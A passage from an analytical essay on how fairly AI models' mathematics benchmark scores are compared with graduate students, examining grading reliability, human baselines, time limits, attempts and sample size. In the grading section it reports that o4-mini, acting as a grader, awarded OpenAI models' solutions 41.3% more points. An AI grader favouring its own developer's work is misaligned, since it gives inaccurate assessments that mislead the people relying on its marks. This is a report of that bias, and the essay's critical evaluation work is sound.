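GPT-5.5 would probably score much higher than 48.9 on an ordinary qualifying exam. The drop between the two sets is more informative than either score because both sets were selected and marked in the same way. However, with 45 problems, each one is worth 2.2 points, and the drop ranges from 6.5 to 28.7 points across models.

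*MathSight* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite, with models doing better on "graduate" problems than on "undergraduate" ones. The benchmark has 2,048 problems, 661 of them with an image. It defines its own standard for the labels, in which calculus is a typical undergraduate course but a problem can count as graduate-level for other reasons, such as needing more than three steps of reasoning. *MathSight* labels 603 of the 661 image problems "graduate", although 543 of the 661 are calculus problems. Only 58 image problems are labelled "undergraduate", so at least 485 of the calculus problems must have the graduate label.

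The mix of question types explains part of the reversal. Among the text-only problems, ByteDance's Doubao-seed-1.6 got 91% of the proof questions right but only 33% of the others. Proof questions make up about 24% of the text-only graduate problems and 15% of the undergraduate ones. If the model had those same success rates at both levels, it would still score about 47% on the graduate problems and 42% on the undergraduate ones.

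Both of Doubao's scores are also questionable. Wang and colleagues marked proofs with a prompt that asked only for a "Yes" or "No" on whether the proof was correct, which is very lenient if the grader overlooks errors. Their marking of final answers could be too harsh. For example, they count the model's answer to one differential equation, y = 2x − 2 arctan(eˣ), as an error, but it is correct and the reference solution is just written in a different form.

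The "undergraduate" and "graduate" labels describe how the researchers sorted the questions, not the level of the solver. The models in this study had not mastered graduate mathematics before undergraduate mathematics.

### Who marks the proofs

Marking proofs is slow. Gonzalez and colleagues needed more than 1,000 hours of expert time to mark about 1,300 proofs. Many researchers therefore use a model as the grader, and the reliability of their results depends on how well the model grades.

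In early 2025, AI models could be very inaccurate graders. Petrov and colleagues had three models re-mark the USAMO solutions, giving them the marking scheme and a correct solution. Human judges had given o3-mini's solutions an average of 0.9 out of 42, but o3-mini gave them 19.5, about 22 times as much. o4-mini was much closer to the human judges overall, but it favoured solutions by OpenAI's models, awarding them 41.3% more points.

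QEDBench measures this gap at university level. Its 48 expert graders all had PhD-level training in mathematics or theoretical computer science, and each marked problems in their own field. Where possible, two experts marked each problem independently and a third settled disagreements. Marks ran from 0 to 1, and a proof passed with at least 0.9, which meant it was complete apart from minor gaps in the explanation. Seven models then marked the same proofs.

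| Grader | Share of all proofs passed | Share of flawed proofs passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human experts | 67.7% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

GPT-5.2 Pro's overall pass rate is close to the experts' partly because its mistakes cancel out. Out of 1,000 proofs, the experts would pass 677 and fail 323. GPT-5.2 Pro would pass 741, including 123 of the 323 flawed ones, and reject 59 that the experts had passed. About one in six of the proofs it passed would be wrong. That error rate might be tolerable for estimating an average score, but not for deciding whether a particular theorem has been proved.

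The bias also depends on the subject. The marks Llama 4 Maverick gave in combinatorics were 0.36 too high on average, whereas those Grok 4 gave in complex analysis were 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues think that experts in complex analysis allow routine steps to be left out, while models deduct marks for the omission. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric that penalised the use of advanced theorems without proof, the correlation between its marks and the experts' barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67.

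These results seem to conflict with the Columbia study, where GPT-4o's marks out of 100 were on average within four points of the authors'. But almost all of the answers in that study were good, and the lowest mark the authors gave was 74, so the agreement is weak evidence that GPT-4o can spot bad answers.

More recent models make a different mix of mistakes. Kong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge 888 proofs, chosen partly because they were hard to judge. It accepted 112 flawed proofs but also rejected 95 valid ones, nearly always because it was too strict about conventional omissions or notation. For their own benchmark, they instead trained a grader that accepts a proof only if it finds no fatal error in eight separate readings. On 94 proofs held out from its training, it accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones.

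These error rates are large enough to affect the benchmark's scores. If a model's true share of valid proofs is p, the grader will mark about 0.794p + 0.15(1 − p) of its proofs as valid. By this formula, GPT-5.5's recorded scores of 64.5 and 48.9 would correspond to true shares of about 77% and 53%, a gap of 24 points instead of 16. The real correction is probably smaller, because the 94 test proofs were harder to judge than usual, but the published scores are still best read as approximate.

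Human marks are not exact either. When Schmitt and colleagues had different mathematicians mark the same proofs on a 0-to-3 scale, the mathematicians gave identical marks only 56.2% of the time and were within one mark of each other 89.6% of the time. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in USAMO solutions and had two people mark each one on a scale of 0 to 7. The two gave identical marks 58% of the time. They still agreed with each other better than any of the 20 models tested agreed with the human marks, by a standard measure that corrects for agreement by chance. For now, it seems sensible to use models as grading assistants whose marks a person can check, as Sapkota and Murshed (2026) recommend for undergraduate exams in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*.

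When models are compared with students, it matters even more that the same graders mark both. *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025) gave GPT's answers to the exam graders of an undergraduate algorithms course, who didn't know whether a student or a model had written them. The Columbia study could have done the same by mixing o1's answers in with a year's real exam scripts, which would also have supplied the missing student marks.

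## Checking which people the model was compared with

Even with blind grading, a comparison between a model and students depends on which students took the test. The same model could beat the first-year students in a department and lose to the third-years. The term "the average graduate student" is imprecise because there is no agreed way to work out the average.

### Defining the average

The students' country matters because it affects how much mathematics they know when they start a PhD. Many American students begin straight after a bachelor's degree, whereas students in much of Europe usually finish a master's degree first, so a first-year student in Germany may already know what an American first-year is about to learn. Departments within one country also differ a lot in how selective they are.

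The year of study can raise or lower the average score. Some students leave after failing their qualifying exams, so fourth-years are a more select group than first-years. But students who have just studied for those exams remember algebra, analysis and topology well, and many fourth-years have hardly used two of the three since. A second-year could easily do better than a fourth-year on a broad written test, despite being much further from writing a thesis.

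"Average" can refer to the mean or the median. Suppose five students score 20, 25, 30, 35 and 90. Their mean is 40 and their median is 30. A model that scores 36 is below the mean but above the median, and it outscores four of the five students.

Specialisation causes the most trouble. Suppose that a test has ten questions each in algebra, analysis and topology, and that three students each know one of these fields well:

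| | Algebra | Analysis | Topology | Total out of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algebra student | 9 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Analysis student | 3 | 9 | 3 | 15 |
| Topology student | 3 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| Model | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 |

The model outscores every student overall, 21 to 15, but scores lower than each student in that student's own field, 7 to 9. Someone could truthfully report either result. The total is the fairer comparison for a qualifying exam that covers several core subjects, while the own-field scores are more relevant to thesis work.

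Narrowing the test to algebra doesn't reverse the result by itself, because the three students average only 5 out of 10 in algebra. The model scores lower only if the algebra student alone takes the algebra questions. Jiang and colleagues came close to this by giving their FATE problems only to algebraists.

### Soohak's five teams

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SOOHAK*, describe a human baseline that includes several kinds of mathematician. They built the Soohak benchmark for a South Korean government competition between teams developing AI models. Its Challenge set has 340 new problems at graduate or near-research level. A companion set, Soohak-Mini, has 702 problems that range from school olympiads to early graduate courses.

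For the human baseline, Son and colleagues recruited five teams of five people and gave them the same 79 problems. Thirty came from the Challenge set, and the other 49 were easier "calibration" problems. The teams had a nominal 4.5 hours. They could write programs, use computer algebra systems and search the web for reference material, but they could not use language models. The organisers also asked them to avoid AI-assisted search. Only a correct final answer counted.

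| Team | Members | Problems solved out of 79 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Computer science students (undergraduate and master's) with long olympiad experience | Fewer than 25 |
| B | Mathematics undergraduates with olympiad experience, including an IMO silver medal | 30 (38%) |
| C | Mathematics undergraduates with two IMO gold medals and a silver | 25 (32%) |
| D | Mathematics students with more of a programming background | Fewer than 25 |
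| E | PhD holders in mathematics and computer science, most with published mathematical research | Fewer than 25 |
| All teams combined | Problems that at least one team solved | 40 (50.6%) |
| Gemini-3-Pro | One attempt per problem | 48 (60.8%) |

Google's Gemini-3-Pro solved 18 more problems than the best team and 8 more than all 25 people combined. Several other models also beat team B, but none beat the combined total. Combining the people's results favours them, so Gemini-3-Pro's lead over that total is a strong result.

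The teams also solved many of the same problems. Team B solved 30 of the 40 problems in the combined total, so the other four teams added only ten. Team B must also have solved at least 15 of the 25 problems that team C solved.

None of the five teams consisted of mathematics PhD students. The scores of such students can't be reliably estimated by interpolating between the undergraduates and the PhD holders, because the PhD holders scored lower than teams B and C, so scores on this test evidently don't rise steadily with years of training.

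The undergraduates on Teams B and C were also very unusual. Each country can send only six contestants to the IMO each year, and most mathematics PhD students never competed there. Five average PhD students would probably also have lost to Gemini-3-Pro on these 79 problems, since it beat stronger contest solvers by a wide margin.

That conclusion doesn't extend to o1 or o3. Son and colleagues tested neither, and Gemini-3-Pro is a much later model. Their method of choosing problems also makes Soohak a poor test of o3-class models. They admitted most Challenge problems only if several large models, including DeepSeek-R1, had failed to solve them. A model of similar strength would therefore tend to score badly on those problems, whereas nobody removed the problems that students found easy.

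### Why the researchers scored below the undergraduates

Son and colleagues attribute the researchers' result to a "task-format mismatch" rather than a gap in ability. They say the likely causes are the 4.5-hour limit, which favors the short solutions that contest training teaches people to look for, and the test's many subjects, which give little advantage to someone who knows one of them deeply.

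The time limit was short by the standards of mathematical research. Five people working for 4.5 hours have 22.5 hours between them, or about 17 minutes for each of the 79 problems. The mathematicians who wrote Challenge problems often needed a day or more for each one. Teams B and C attempted only 38 and 44 of the 79 problems, so choosing which ones to try was a large part of the task.

The content probably also favoured contest solvers. Son and colleagues used a language model to sort the problems by style, and it labelled 401 of the 702 Soohak-Mini problems and 77 of the 340 Challenge problems as olympiad-style. If the 49 calibration problems came from Soohak-Mini, and each part of the test had the same mix of styles as the set it came from, about 35 of the 79 problems were olympiad-style and about 21 were standard undergraduate material. The researchers would have had to return to subjects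 they had last practised years earlier.

They would also have met few problems from their own fields. Of the 1,141 problems in the whole collection, 269 are in number theory, but only eight are in partial differential equations and one is in functional analysis. These counts include 99 ill-posed problems that were not part of the human test. A test of 79 problems with this mix would contain about 19 on number theory and, on average, half a problem on partial differential equations.

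The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* says that contests with whole-number answers, such as the AIME, usually call for rather different skills. Son and colleagues themselves think that the answer format distorts the choice of problems.

This makes the explanation plausible, but Son and colleagues didn't test it. If format was the main cause, the researchers should have done relatively better on the 30 Challenge problems than on the other 49, and should have gained more from extra time than the undergraduates. Son and colleagues don't report results by problem type or from a longer session.

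There are at least two other explanations for part of the gap:

- Team E included computer scientists. Team A, whose members had moved from olympiads to computer science, also did worse than the pure mathematics teams. Some of the researchers' low score may come from the same difference in background.
- The way a team organised itself seems to have mattered a lot. Team B divided the work and cross-checked answers, and 79% of its attempts were correct. Team C worked in parallel with some internal competition, and only 57% of its attempts were correct. With team B's accuracy, team C would have solved about 35 problems and come first.

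The results of teams B and C are also a reason to doubt that contest training explains everything, because the team with two IMO gold medals finished behind the team with one silver. With only one team of each kind, it is hard to separate what the members knew from how they worked together that day.

"Format, not ability" is also too sharp a contrast, because solving short problems quickly in many subjects is an ability, and the researchers may have been worse at it than the undergraduates. They mainly use other abilities at work, so Gemini-3-Pro's lead over them is good evidence that the model was better at this kind of test, but much weaker evidence about how it would compare with them on one question in their own field over a month.

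### How people came to take part, and how hard they tried

People who agree to spend half a day on difficult mathematics are probably better at it, or at least enjoy it more, than people who decline, so this selection tends to raise human scores. Soohak's organisers went further by inviting people with strong contest or research records.

Low motivation has the opposite effect. A PhD student has good reason to prepare for a qualifying exam, since failing it can end the degree, but a study participant risks very little. Son and colleagues paid participants $340 and mention no bonus for correct answers. They noticed that people seemed more engaged when they shared a room than when they worked alone. People also tended to skip long problems with a lot of notation, even when these were not especially hard, while the models' effort varied less with problem length.

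*ChatBench* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much paying people for correct answers matters. It reports one pilot with 100 online participants who received no bonus for correct answers, and another with 60 who did. Mean accuracy was higher with the bonus in 19 of 27 combinations of mathematics dataset, AI model and way of answering. If the bonus made no difference and the comparisons were independent, accuracy would be higher with the bonus in at least 19 of the 27 about 3% of the time. However, the comparisons were not independent, since they shared participants, and in two of the three ways of answering, people had help from an AI model. The paper says incentives improved performance "a little", which seems about right.

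*Artificial Effort* (2026) tested prompts that mentioned payment and found no significant overall effect on language models' performance. The paper argues that a model has no "effort margin" to adjust, because the same computation runs whether or not the prompt mentions a reward. This slightly oversimplifies reasoning models, which can spend more or less time on a question. But the operator can set that effort directly, whereas the organiser of a human baseline can only encourage people to try.

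Low motivation probably led Soohak's teams to miss a few problems, but the *ChatBench* pilots suggest its effect is far too small to explain the 18-problem gap between team B and Gemini-3-Pro. When the result is close, such as 73% for a model and 71% for students, a modest bonus could change who comes out ahead.

### Comparisons that had no student scores

The phrase "average mathematics graduate student" predates reasoning models. In February 2023, Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues concluded in *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* that ChatGPT's mathematical abilities were "significantly below those of an average mathematics graduate student". They joked that anyone who wanted to pass a university exam would do better to copy from an average peer than to use ChatGPT.

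The researchers gave ChatGPT 728 prompts. Some were exercises from textbooks for advanced undergraduate or first-year graduate courses, including Walter Rudin's *Functional Analysis* and James Munkres's *Topology*. Others involved filling gaps in proofs, evaluating integrals, solving olympiad problems or recalling definitions. The researchers rated each answer themselves, from 1 for failing to understand the question to 5 for a perfect answer. They set the pass mark at 3.5, halfway between 5 and 2, the rating for an answer that showed an understanding of the question but was entirely wrong. The average rating was 3.2.

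No graduate students took the test. In a datasheet for a later version, Frieder and colleagues answer "No" when asked whether the dataset relates to people. They therefore judged how an "average graduate student" would perform rather than measuring it. Their judgement was at least informed, since the raters ranged from people with master's degrees in mathematics to professors and would have known plenty of graduate students.

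The judgement is more believable for some types of question than for others. ChatGPT gave x³/3 + C as the integral of x²/2, when the correct answer is x³/6 + C. An average graduate student would rarely make that mistake, and would probably have beaten this version of ChatGPT on calculations and textbook exercises.

ChatGPT did very badly on the olympiad problems, with no ratings of 5 and only two ratings of 4, but many graduate students might also have averaged less than 3.5 on them. Frieder and colleagues say that these problems can be difficult for professional mathematicians too. By contrast, ChatGPT averaged 4.3 when it had to name a mathematical object from a description. It could plausibly have beaten many students at this, because the descriptions came from several fields and it only had to recall a name.

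This version of ChatGPT was an ordinary chatbot from January 2023, so its results are not evidence against o1 or o3. The study is still a useful example because readers can easily overlook the lack of student scores when the conclusion seems obviously true.

An online forum discussion in early 2025 shows how much people can disagree when there is no human baseline. One participant, puzzled that AI models did so well on benchmarks and so badly at research, wrote that o3 scored higher on FrontierMath than the top graduate students and invited corrections. Several people replied.

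One person replied that o3 probably did beat mediocre graduate students but not the best ones. They had tried five GPQA questions from different fields and got four right, a much better rate than the published figure for experts. They concluded that GPQA must have tested "very mediocre grad students", and guessed that the same was true of FrontierMath.

Five questions are far too few to support this. Someone as accurate as GPQA's experts, who scored 65%, would get at least four out of five right about 43% of the time. The result does suggest that the person was better than the skilled non-experts in the GPQA study, who scored 34% and would do this well only about 5% of the time. But it provides hardly any evidence that the experts were weak, and none about FrontierMath.

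Another commenter made a more useful distinction, guessing that o3 would outscore the graduate students who were best at research, but not those who were best at contest problems and at solving problems quickly in arbitrary fields. On this view, o3 might have ranked in about the top 1% of American mathematics graduate students on FrontierMath, or roughly the top 200. Soohak's results fit the first part of this guess, since its contest-trained undergraduates did better than its researchers. The top-1% figure wasn't based on any student scores. It also depended on o3 scoring about 25%, which the released version didn't.

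The participants were mostly arguing about average graduate students, a group that nobody had tested. Even after Epoch AI had its own score for o3-mini, Glazer was describing a forthcoming competition that would "establish a sort of human baseline" for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports on that competition, but its roughly forty competitors were exceptional undergraduates and subject experts, not average graduate students.

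### What to report about a human baseline

Many benchmark papers give too little information to judge how models compare with people. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited reports on 101 benchmarks for models that answer questions about images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for participants. Mathematics papers may be better or worse, but the same omissions would make a claim about graduate students very hard to check.

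*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology. Its requirements for human baselines aren't specific to those subjects, and Soohak meets some of them much better than others:

| What the standard asks for | What Son and colleagues report |
| --- | --- |
| Number of participants | 25 people, in five teams of five |
| Qualifications | Contest medals and general academic level, but not the researchers' specialities |
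| Recruitment | They invited the participants, but don't explain how they found or chose them |
| Performance statistics | Team scores and combined coverage, with no individual scores |
| Test conditions | Nominal time limit, permitted tools and payment, with a warning that conditions varied between sessions |
| Differences from the AI test | A warning that people had limits on time while models had limits on tokens, and that the two are not directly comparable |

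Any claim about an average depends on how the participants were recruited, and that information is missing. Many of the medals on the teams' lists come from Korean contests, so most of the participants probably studied in South Korea. That would suit a comparison with strong Korean contestants, but it limits what we can conclude from the results about mathematics students elsewhere.

The standard also calls for a justification if the human figure is neither a mean nor the same measure as the model's. Son and colleagues compare the models' single-attempt scores with the share of problems that at least one team solved, on the grounds that no single group covers the whole range of the benchmark. This combined figure is a reasonable way to show that people can solve many of the problems, but it is a poor substitute for an average, because the mean score of the five teams was at most about 32%,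 well below the 50.6% they reached together.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* also allows tests without a human baseline if the report explains why one would not be appropriate or feasible and offers another point of reference, such as expert judgement. Frieder and colleagues could have met most of this requirement with one sentence explaining that the comparison was their own estimate of what students could do.

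Even with full reporting, Soohak's teams wouldn't represent average PhD students. To compare a model with average PhD students, Son and colleagues would have needed to test students chosen at random from several departments and record each one's score, years of study and field. Readers could then see whether the model had beaten the typical student on the whole test, specialists in their own fields, or both.

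## Checking time, tools, attempts and sample size

Even a well-chosen group of people can be hard to compare with a model if they worked under different conditions. Epoch AI's 2025 competition at MIT is a good example to work through, because an o3-class model and several teams of strong mathematicians tried the same FrontierMath problems, and the published figures are detailed enough to check.

### The competition at MIT

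Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* announced a contest for 30 March 2025. About forty people took part, in eight teams of four or five. They had to demonstrate exceptional mathematical ability, for example with a PhD or a very strong contest record as an undergraduate. Most teams had a roughly even mix of undergraduates and subject experts. The experts could include people still working on a PhD, so some graduate students may well have taken part. Any who did were not average graduate students, and their results are combined with everyone else's.

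Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. Seven were "general" problems that a good undergraduate could attempt. The other 16 were "advanced" problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, which Epoch AI picked to suit the experts. Teams could search the internet and write programs, but they couldn't use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team. o4-mini, at its medium reasoning setting, had one attempt at each problem.

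| | Share solved | Problems solved out of 23 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest team score | 13% | 3 |
| Average team score | 19% | 4.4 |
| o4-mini | 22% | 5 |
| Highest team score | 26% | 6 |
| All eight teams combined | 35% | 8 |

In a preliminary test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved exactly the same five problems as o4-mini.

The choice of problems favoured the people. FrontierMath covers far more fields than one person can know well, so Epoch AI thought models very likely already beat people on the full benchmark. It wanted to compare reasoning more than knowledge, so it chose problems that needed less background or matched the participants' backgrounds. Internet access probably favoured the people too, since Epoch AI's usual set-up for testing models at the time included Python but no web search.

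The scoring system may have put the teams at a disadvantage in the published comparison, which counts every problem equally. An advanced problem earned two points and a general problem one, and a team got an extra point for each of the five subject categories in which it solved anything. A team that solved four general problems in one category would get five points, while a team that solved two advanced problems in different categories would get six. With up to $1,000 for the winning team, teams had good reason to spend time on hard problems.

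o4-mini also matched teams, not individuals. Someone working alone for 4.5 hours would presumably have solved fewer problems than a team of five that included them. o4-mini would therefore probably have beaten an average graduate student working alone on these problems, even though it only drew level with the average team.

### How much 23 problems can tell us

o4-mini outscored the average team by about half a problem. With one fewer correct answer, it would have scored 17% and finished below the average.

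If the 23 problems are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, a score of 5 out of 23 gives a rough 95% interval of about 10% to 42% for the true success rate, by the standard Wilson method. To reduce the margin to 3 points either way, Epoch AI would have needed more than 700 problems, over twice as many as FrontierMath contains.

The interval slightly overstates the uncertainty in the comparison, because the teams and o4-mini worked on the same problems and an unusually hard selection would have lowered both scores. But it's still much too wide to treat 22% as better than 19%. Epoch AI reasonably called the two results "roughly on par".

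Looking only at easier problems doesn't make the comparison much clearer, because there were so few of them. On the eight problems that needed no more than undergraduate background, o4-mini and the average team each solved about half. The 95% confidence interval for a score of 4 out of 8 runs from about 22% to 78%.

### Combined coverage and repeated attempts

The teams' combined score of 35% is the human counterpart of a pass@8 score. Such a score rises less when different attempts solve the same problems. For example, Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but four were the same both times, so it solved eight different problems in total.

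If each of the eight MIT teams had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, the chance that at least one team solved a given problem would be 1 − 0.81⁸, or about 81%. The teams together would then have solved about 19 of the 23 problems, but they actually solved eight.

The teams averaged 19%, or about 35 correct answers in total, all to the same eight problems. On average, more than four teams solved each of these, and no team solved any of the other 15. The teams evidently found the same problems manageable, so a ninth team of the same kind would probably have added little to the number of problems solved.

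o4-mini solved only problems that at least one team had also solved. It got five of the eight, or 63%, while the average team got 55% of them.

A model's repeated attempts also tend to solve the same problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 29% on Tiers 1–3 with one run and 43% with eight. If every problem had been equally hard and the runs independent, eight runs would have solved about 94%. The researcher also ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them. More attempts help mainly on problems that a model can sometimes solve.

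o4-mini would probably have gained from extra attempts as well. On the full benchmark it solved 19% of the problems in Epoch AI's standard test, but 33% at least once in a separate set of 20 runs. The teams' 35% is therefore an unfair comparison for its single attempt.

The average team score isn't entirely fair either. No team had experts in all four advanced subjects, so combining the teams added knowledge as well as extra attempts. A team without a topologist had little chance of solving a hard topology problem, and nine more afternoons might not have helped. Epoch AI estimated that a fair human score on these problems would be between the average and combined scores, at about 20% to 30%.

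### Adjusting the score for difficulty

Epoch AI also wanted a human baseline for the whole of FrontierMath, which at that point had relatively more Tier 2 problems and fewer Tier 3 problems than the competition. It calculated the share solved in each tier, then weighted the tiers as in the full benchmark:

| Tier | Problems in the competition | Share of the competition | Share of FrontierMath | Value of one problem after weighting |
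| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 17% | 20% | 5 points |
| 2 | 3 | 13% | 40% | 13.3 points |
| 3 | 16 | 70% | 40% | 2.5 points |

This raised the average team score from 19% to about 30% and the combined score from 35% to 52%. The two raised scores are the main source of the claim that the human baseline on FrontierMath is "somewhere between 30-50%".

The same adjustment can be tested on o4-mini, which was also run on the full benchmark. Weighting its competition results by tier gives about 37%, roughly double its actual score of 19%. Epoch AI itself reported this mismatch and doubted that the adjustment was sound. It suggested that the competition's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems may have been easier than others in those tiers.

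Chance could also explain much of the mismatch. o4-mini's five correct answers produce an adjusted score of about 37% only if one was in Tier 1, two in Tier 2 and two in Tier 3. The two Tier 2 problems then contribute 27 of the 37 points. If o4-mini had missed one of them, its adjusted score would have been 23%, close to the true figure. Tier 2 had only three problems, which is far too few when one problem can change the result by 13 points.

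Judging from the published percentages, the human teams between them seem to have solved all four Tier 1 problems, two of the three in Tier 2, and two of the 16 in Tier 3. If so, o4-mini solved every Tier 2 and Tier 3 problem that any team did, but missed three of the four easiest problems. That would fit the common complaint that models fail on problems that a person of similar ability would solve, although four problems are very weak evidence.

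If the adjustment exaggerated the human scores as much as it exaggerated o4-mini's, the 30% and 52% would fall to about 15% and 27%. These estimates are also unreliable, but they are a reason to think that 30–50% may be too high. It is safest to quote the raw counts with a description of the problems.

### Time and cost

A team with 4.5 hours for 23 problems has less than 12 minutes per problem if its members all work together. If they split up the problems, they have between 47 and 59 minutes of one person's time for each, around three times as much as Soohak's teams had. o4-mini took about 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Participants who answered a survey after the event had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem.

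A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, so the time limit probably lowered the teams' scores. Epoch AI thought the teams might have done substantially better with more time, but the size of the improvement is hard to estimate because no one tested them with a longer limit.

There is some evidence from machine learning that people gained more from extra time than o1 did. *PaperBench* (2025) tests whether AI systems can replicate published AI research. o1 worked for 36 hours, while people worked part-time over four weeks and logged their hours. o1 was ahead at first, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and overtook o1 after 24 hours. Replicating experiments is very different from proving theorems, but the result suggests that a 4.5-hour limit may favour a model over people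 who would normally have days.

Later models can handle longer problems. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, studied 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 problems from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematics and programming. They measured each problem's difficulty by how long its five fastest human solvers took. They then estimated the length of problem that a model would solve half the time:

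- For Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, it was about 5 minutes.
- For GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, it was about 4.3 hours.

The 4.3-hour figure is uncertain because only three or four of the problems took people longer. It is also based on unusually fast solvers. An average graduate student might need days for the same problem, or never solve it, so the figure probably understates GPT-5.4's lead over such a student on these problems.

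Success rates still fell as problems got longer. For GPT-5.4, the pattern was close to exponential decay with a half-life of about 4 hours, which would mean a 50% chance of success on a 4-hour problem and 25% on an 8-hour one. A constant chance per hour of making an unrecoverable mistake would produce this pattern. Holmes and Schmitt are cautious about that explanation because a Project Euler problem often depends on one good idea rather than a long chain of steps.

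They also tested Gowers's suggestion that, as proofs get longer, the time models need to find them grows much faster than the time mathematicians need. They found the opposite on Project Euler, where GPT-5.4 used only about 4.4 times as many tokens per correct answer on a problem that took people ten times as long. But this calculation leaves out problems that the model failed more than half the time, and models are very fast at the programming part, so Gowers could still be right about research proofs.

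Holmes and Schmitt's method of measuring token use is useful more generally. They divide all the tokens a model generates, including those in failed attempts, by the number of correct answers. If a model uses 50,000 tokens on each of four attempts and gets one right, it used 200,000 tokens per correct answer. Leaving out failed attempts can greatly understate token use, since a typical failed attempt in their data used about 2.5 times as many tokens as a typical successful one.

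The same method gives a rough cost for the MIT teams. At the guaranteed $150 each, forty people cost about $6,000 before prizes, or about $170 for each of their 35 correct answers. The guaranteed pay comes to only $33 an hour, which is probably less than their time was worth. Comparing this cost with o4-mini's would also require the price of its 23 attempts, which the published results leave out. Epoch AI's *AI in math* notes that AI systems get a fixed budget on Epoch's newer Erdős benchmark. This at least keeps comparisons between models fair.

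### The forecast for the end of 2025

After the competition, Epoch AI predicted that models would probably "unambiguously exceed this threshold by the end of the year", meaning the human range of 30–50%. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported a new record of 40.3% on Tiers 1–3, still within that range. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50% in March 2026, according to Epoch AI.

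The forecast was therefore wrong by its own measure, because even two months after its deadline the best score had only reached the top of the human range. If that range was too high, as the failed check on o4-mini suggests, models may have passed the true human level well before December. GPT-5 had already scored 29% in October, while the average team scored 19% on the competition problems, but the two sets of problems were different.

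A claim that a model has "unambiguously" passed people is hard to support when the human score is so uncertain. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines against a checklist and found shortcomings in how researchers design and report them. Epoch AI's competition was more open than many, but its baseline still depended heavily on how one combined the teams and weighted the problems.

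The comparison is less close for the models of late 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3, whereas the human scores come from the uncorrected problems. Even if every error in FrontierMath had cost the teams credit for a correct answer, dividing the average team's adjusted 30% by 0.58 would raise it to only 52%. Greg Burnham argues in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) that text-only, easily graded tests of tasks that experts finish in several hours are now obsolete. That seems right for a competition like the one at MIT.

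### Attempts and tools in the Leipzig benchmark

A newer set of problems shows how much a model's score can depend on the number of attempts and the tools available. In April and May 2026, 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions with known answers, mostly at a three-day workshop in Leipzig. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The questions build on published research, and each has a final answer, such as a number, a polynomial or a formula, that should be hard to guess.

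Three models attempted every question 20 times:

| Model | Average share correct per run | Questions solved at least once | Solved in at least 10 of 20 runs | Solved in all 20 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 75 | 54 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 44 | 16 | 1 |

GPT-5.5 solved 75%, 52% or 27% of the questions, depending on how success is counted. The 52% figure is the best guide to what someone would get by asking once, while the 75% figure is more useful for judging what the model can sometimes do.

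The choice of measure can change the ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 solved more questions at least once than Gemini 3.1 Pro did, but it was right less often overall. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) explains why this can happen. As the number of attempts grows, pass@k approaches the share of questions that a model has any chance of solving, however small. A question that a model gets right once in 20 runs then counts as much as one it always gets right. The paper proposes reporting the share of questions that a model solves with at least a given reliability instead. The last two columns of the table approximate this measure.

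Many of the failures were missing answers. GPT-5.5 gave no answer in 31% of its runs, but when it did answer, it was right 75% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 answered nearly as often, but its answers were right only 23% of the time. This difference would matter a lot to a professor using the models, because a missing answer wastes less time than a wrong one.

The way the mathematicians selected questions also affected the scores. They could submit a question only if at most three of five models, including GPT-5.5, answered it correctly on the first try. GPT-5.5 solved 44 of the 100 final questions on that first try and an average of 52 in later runs. Part of this gap may come from the selection rule, since a question was more likely to qualify if GPT-5.5 happened to get it wrong. The test conditions may also have differed.

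Tools made an even larger difference. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 questions with web search but no code interpreter, and 90 with both. Without the interpreter, it often used up its token budget on repeated searches, and it left 16 questions unanswered. Answering all 16 correctly would have raised its score only to 84. We can't credit the whole gap to the interpreter, however, because the model also ran at a higher effort setting when it scored 90.

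The spring 2026 models generally did worse when Stump and colleagues let them run code, and they often resorted to brute-force calculations that timed out. The right test conditions therefore depend on the model. For a comparison with students, it seems fairest to let both sides use the software they would normally use, and to also report results without it.

In September 2026, newer models each had a single run at all 100 questions, with web search and, except for Gemini 3.8 Flash, code execution:

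| Model | Questions solved out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 91 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 79 |
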